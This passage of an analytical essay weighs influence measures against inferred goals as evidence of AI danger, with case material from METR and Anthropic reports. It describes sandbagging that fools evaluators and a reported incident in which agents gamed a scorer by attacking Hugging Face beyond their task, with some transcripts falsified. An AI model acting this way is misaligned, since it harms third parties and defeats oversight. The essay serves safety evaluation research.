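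The result of a test can also depend on its length. In an example from the paper, an AI that maximises approval has no reason to build reliance in conversations of fifteen rounds, but it does in conversations of sixteen. A developer could therefore run thousands of short tests and miss behaviour that appears once the system remembers its users for longer. The paper describes its equation as a deliberate caricature, and it has no data on how quickly real people come to rely on advice.

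Inferred goals have this problem too. The AI in that example has the same reward in short and long conversations, so an observer of the short ones could infer its goal correctly and still be surprised by the long ones. To predict the change, the observer would also need to know how people's reliance grows.

There is little direct evidence that measured influence rises with danger. The best evidence so far is the login study, in which an agent's estimated effective empowerment was higher when it typed correct login details, but logging in was part of its job. An increase in influence also may not be a bad sign. Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether a robot that seeks power is a problem if people gain power at the same time.

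### Four systems, and one that holds back

Suppose that two AI systems run national payment networks and two others suggest recipes. In each pair, one system wants to serve its users well and the other wants to do as much damage as it can. For this comparison, we can assume that evaluators measure influence weighted by harm and infer the goals correctly:

| System | Measured influence | Inferred goal | Main risk of error |
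|---|---|---|---|
| Payment network, benign aims | High | Benign | The influence measure raises a false alarm |
| Payment network, harmful aims | High | Harmful | None |
| Recipe adviser, benign aims | Low | Benign | None |
| Recipe adviser, harmful aims | Low | Harmful | The influence measure gives no warning before someone grants the system more access |

In this idealised case, inferred goals do better because they distinguish the two payment systems. The comparison changes if the inference is unreliable, because the harmful payment system could then be classified as benign. That is the worst mistake in the table, and the influence measure doesn't make it.

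Counting bits of influence alone would track danger worse than either. A recipe adviser can write millions of different recipes, so it could easily have more bits of influence than a payment system with a few emergency controls. Effective empowerment also gives a score of zero to a payment system that always does the same harmful thing.

The false alarm about the benign payment system shows a serious limitation, since AI systems often need influence to be useful, as a payment system needs to be able to move money. People can use an influence measure to decide how strong their safeguards need to be, but not to decide which of two equally capable systems to trust. The alarm is still partly justified, because further training could change the system's aims or a thief could take control of it.

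Suppose that the harmful payment system recognises tests and deliberately performs badly in them, which is called *sandbagging*. It also gives benign answers to questions about its preferences. The system would look incompetent in tests of its abilities, its effective empowerment as estimated from the test records would be low, and its inferred utility function would look harmless. These results would seem to confirm one another, but they would all be wrong because they all depend on behaviour that the system controls.

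An evaluator could avoid much of this problem by calculating the system's potential influence from its permissions. Those permissions let the system move money whether or not it shows skill at doing so. But a list of permissions leaves out influence that depends on skill, such as the ability to find an unknown security flaw. To account for that influence, the evaluator might have to assume that the system is at least as capable as the best comparable model. If the evaluator could show that the system was holding back on purpose, this would be evidence about its aims as well as its abilities.

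### What developers and evaluators look at in practice

Several large AI developers plan to add stronger safeguards when a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a set level of ability in an area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. In 2026, these thresholds are based on what a model could do or help someone else do. A model can therefore cross a threshold for cyberattacks even if its behavior has never suggested a goal of attacking anything.

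Thresholds don't depend on the model's goals, but developers don't express them in bits. They choose a few outcomes they regard as severe harms, then test how much a model could help cause them. This is close to weighting influence by harm, with very rough weights. The practice modestly supports that approach, since developers may also have chosen thresholds because abilities are easier to test than motives.

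METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, considers both. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence into three categories:

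- *means*, or what harmful actions the agents could take
- *motive*, or whether they might attempt such actions
- *opportunity*, or whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards.

A measure of potential influence should capture roughly the combination of means and opportunity. Means alone are like the capacity of a model without its filter, and opportunity depends on the filter. Evidence about motive serves the same purpose as an inferred utility function, though METR used evaluations, information from the companies and other sources, and did not fit a utility function to the agents' choices.

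METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against efforts to stop them. The agents' abilities, rather than their possible goals, therefore limited the danger. METR also expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, so this reassurance was temporary. The exercise depended on the cooperation of the companies, which could withdraw without public notice and redact information about themselves.

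A company's assessment of a model's aims can also suggest less danger than its assessment of the model's abilities. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that the model appears to be the best-aligned it had released, meaning roughly that its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. Anthropic also writes that the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones and that people give it more autonomy. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic as believing that the model has no significant coherent misaligned goals but probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released.

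The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* repeats the company's analogy for how a better-behaved AI model can be more dangerous. A careful, experienced mountain guide can put clients in more danger than a careless beginner, because the experienced guide can take them to more dangerous places. Suppose a new model is half as likely as the old one to do something harmful, but could do ten times as much damage. The expected harm is then five times as high, and an evaluator who looked only at the model's aims would think the risk had fallen.

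### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

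An influence measurement made before the test would have depended on how the evaluator modelled the agents' environment. The agents could influence one another in the real environment, but not in the one OpenAI intended, and calculating channel capacity can't reveal a connection that the model leaves out. An evaluator might have found the problem by testing whether the agents could reach one another, but that would have been an ordinary security check, with no need to calculate influence in bits.

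Testing agents individually would also have understated what they could do together. According to METR, the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

Effective empowerment would have been a poor guide to danger even during the attack. METR identified 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for some hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. If 90% of agents make the same choice about joining, that choice can provide at most 0.47 bits of information about what happens next, however much damage the attack does.

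METR investigated the agents' motives mainly by reading the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. It inferred that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they wanted a passing score anyway. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent, quoted in a forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

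None of this suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face, so a search for harmful aims beforehand might have found nothing. Asking what the agents could do if they wanted a high score badly enough would have been more useful. Inferring that each agent wanted to pass its own test would have led to a better prediction, but an incomplete one, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

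The evidence about motive has several weaknesses. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, although all the examples METR saw were small. The team also couldn't run its own experiments on the main model involved. The agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, a question that an inferred utility function should help answer.

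The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover this question and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, so it would do more to prevent the next incident than to stop one already under way.

Incidents can also make developers less confident in their earlier judgements. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is more uncertain because of recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

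### Using both kinds of evidence

No study appears to have applied both a goal-free influence measure and an inferred utility function to the same AI systems and checked which better predicts harm, although a small or recent one may exist. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared three measures in the same random worlds, but none was an inferred utility function, and they compared them as measures of people's power rather than of an AI system's danger. Yang and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference, but as objectives for training an assistant.

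A direct test seems possible. Researchers could train agents to pursue known goals, hide those goals from the evaluators and give the agents different amounts of access in a sealed environment. The evaluators would measure each agent's influence, infer its goals and predict how much harm it would do. The researchers would then let the agents act and compare the predictions with the results.

Until someone runs such a test, we can only illustrate how the two kinds of evidence might work together. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 could do great harm. One system in a hundred has harmful aims, regardless of its influence, so on average there is one system with both. The regulator can measure influence accurately and also has the goal test from earlier, which catches 80% of harmful systems and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones:

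| Which systems the regulator investigates | Average number | Chance of investigating the dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| All that have great influence | 100 | 100% |
| All that fail the goal test | 58 | 80% |
| Only those with great influence that also fail the goal test | 6 | 80% |

The last rule saves a lot of work but misses the dangerous system one time in five. If the dangerous system has learned to pass the goal test, the regulator will almost always miss it under both rules that use the test. The regulator would therefore do better to require basic safeguards for all 100 influential systems and investigate the six more closely.

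On this approach, evidence that a system has harmful aims is a good reason to reduce its access immediately, even if its influence is still small, but evidence of benign aims is a much weaker reason to relax the safeguards on a system that could do great harm. Song and colleagues similarly recommend pairing empowerment with measures of task success and explicit safety checks.

Measuring influence may become less useful, relative to inferring goals, as AI systems improve. *Active Inference* argues that as agents seek out information to resolve their uncertainty, external constraints become less effective, and controlling the agents depends increasingly on shaping their preferences. The paper illustrates this with the small maze described earlier, so it is more of a conjecture about advanced AI than a finding. But if it is right, almost every advanced system will eventually have great influence,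 and measuring influence will do little to distinguish the dangerous ones. Evaluators would then need tests of a system's aims that it can't pass just by working out which answers they want.
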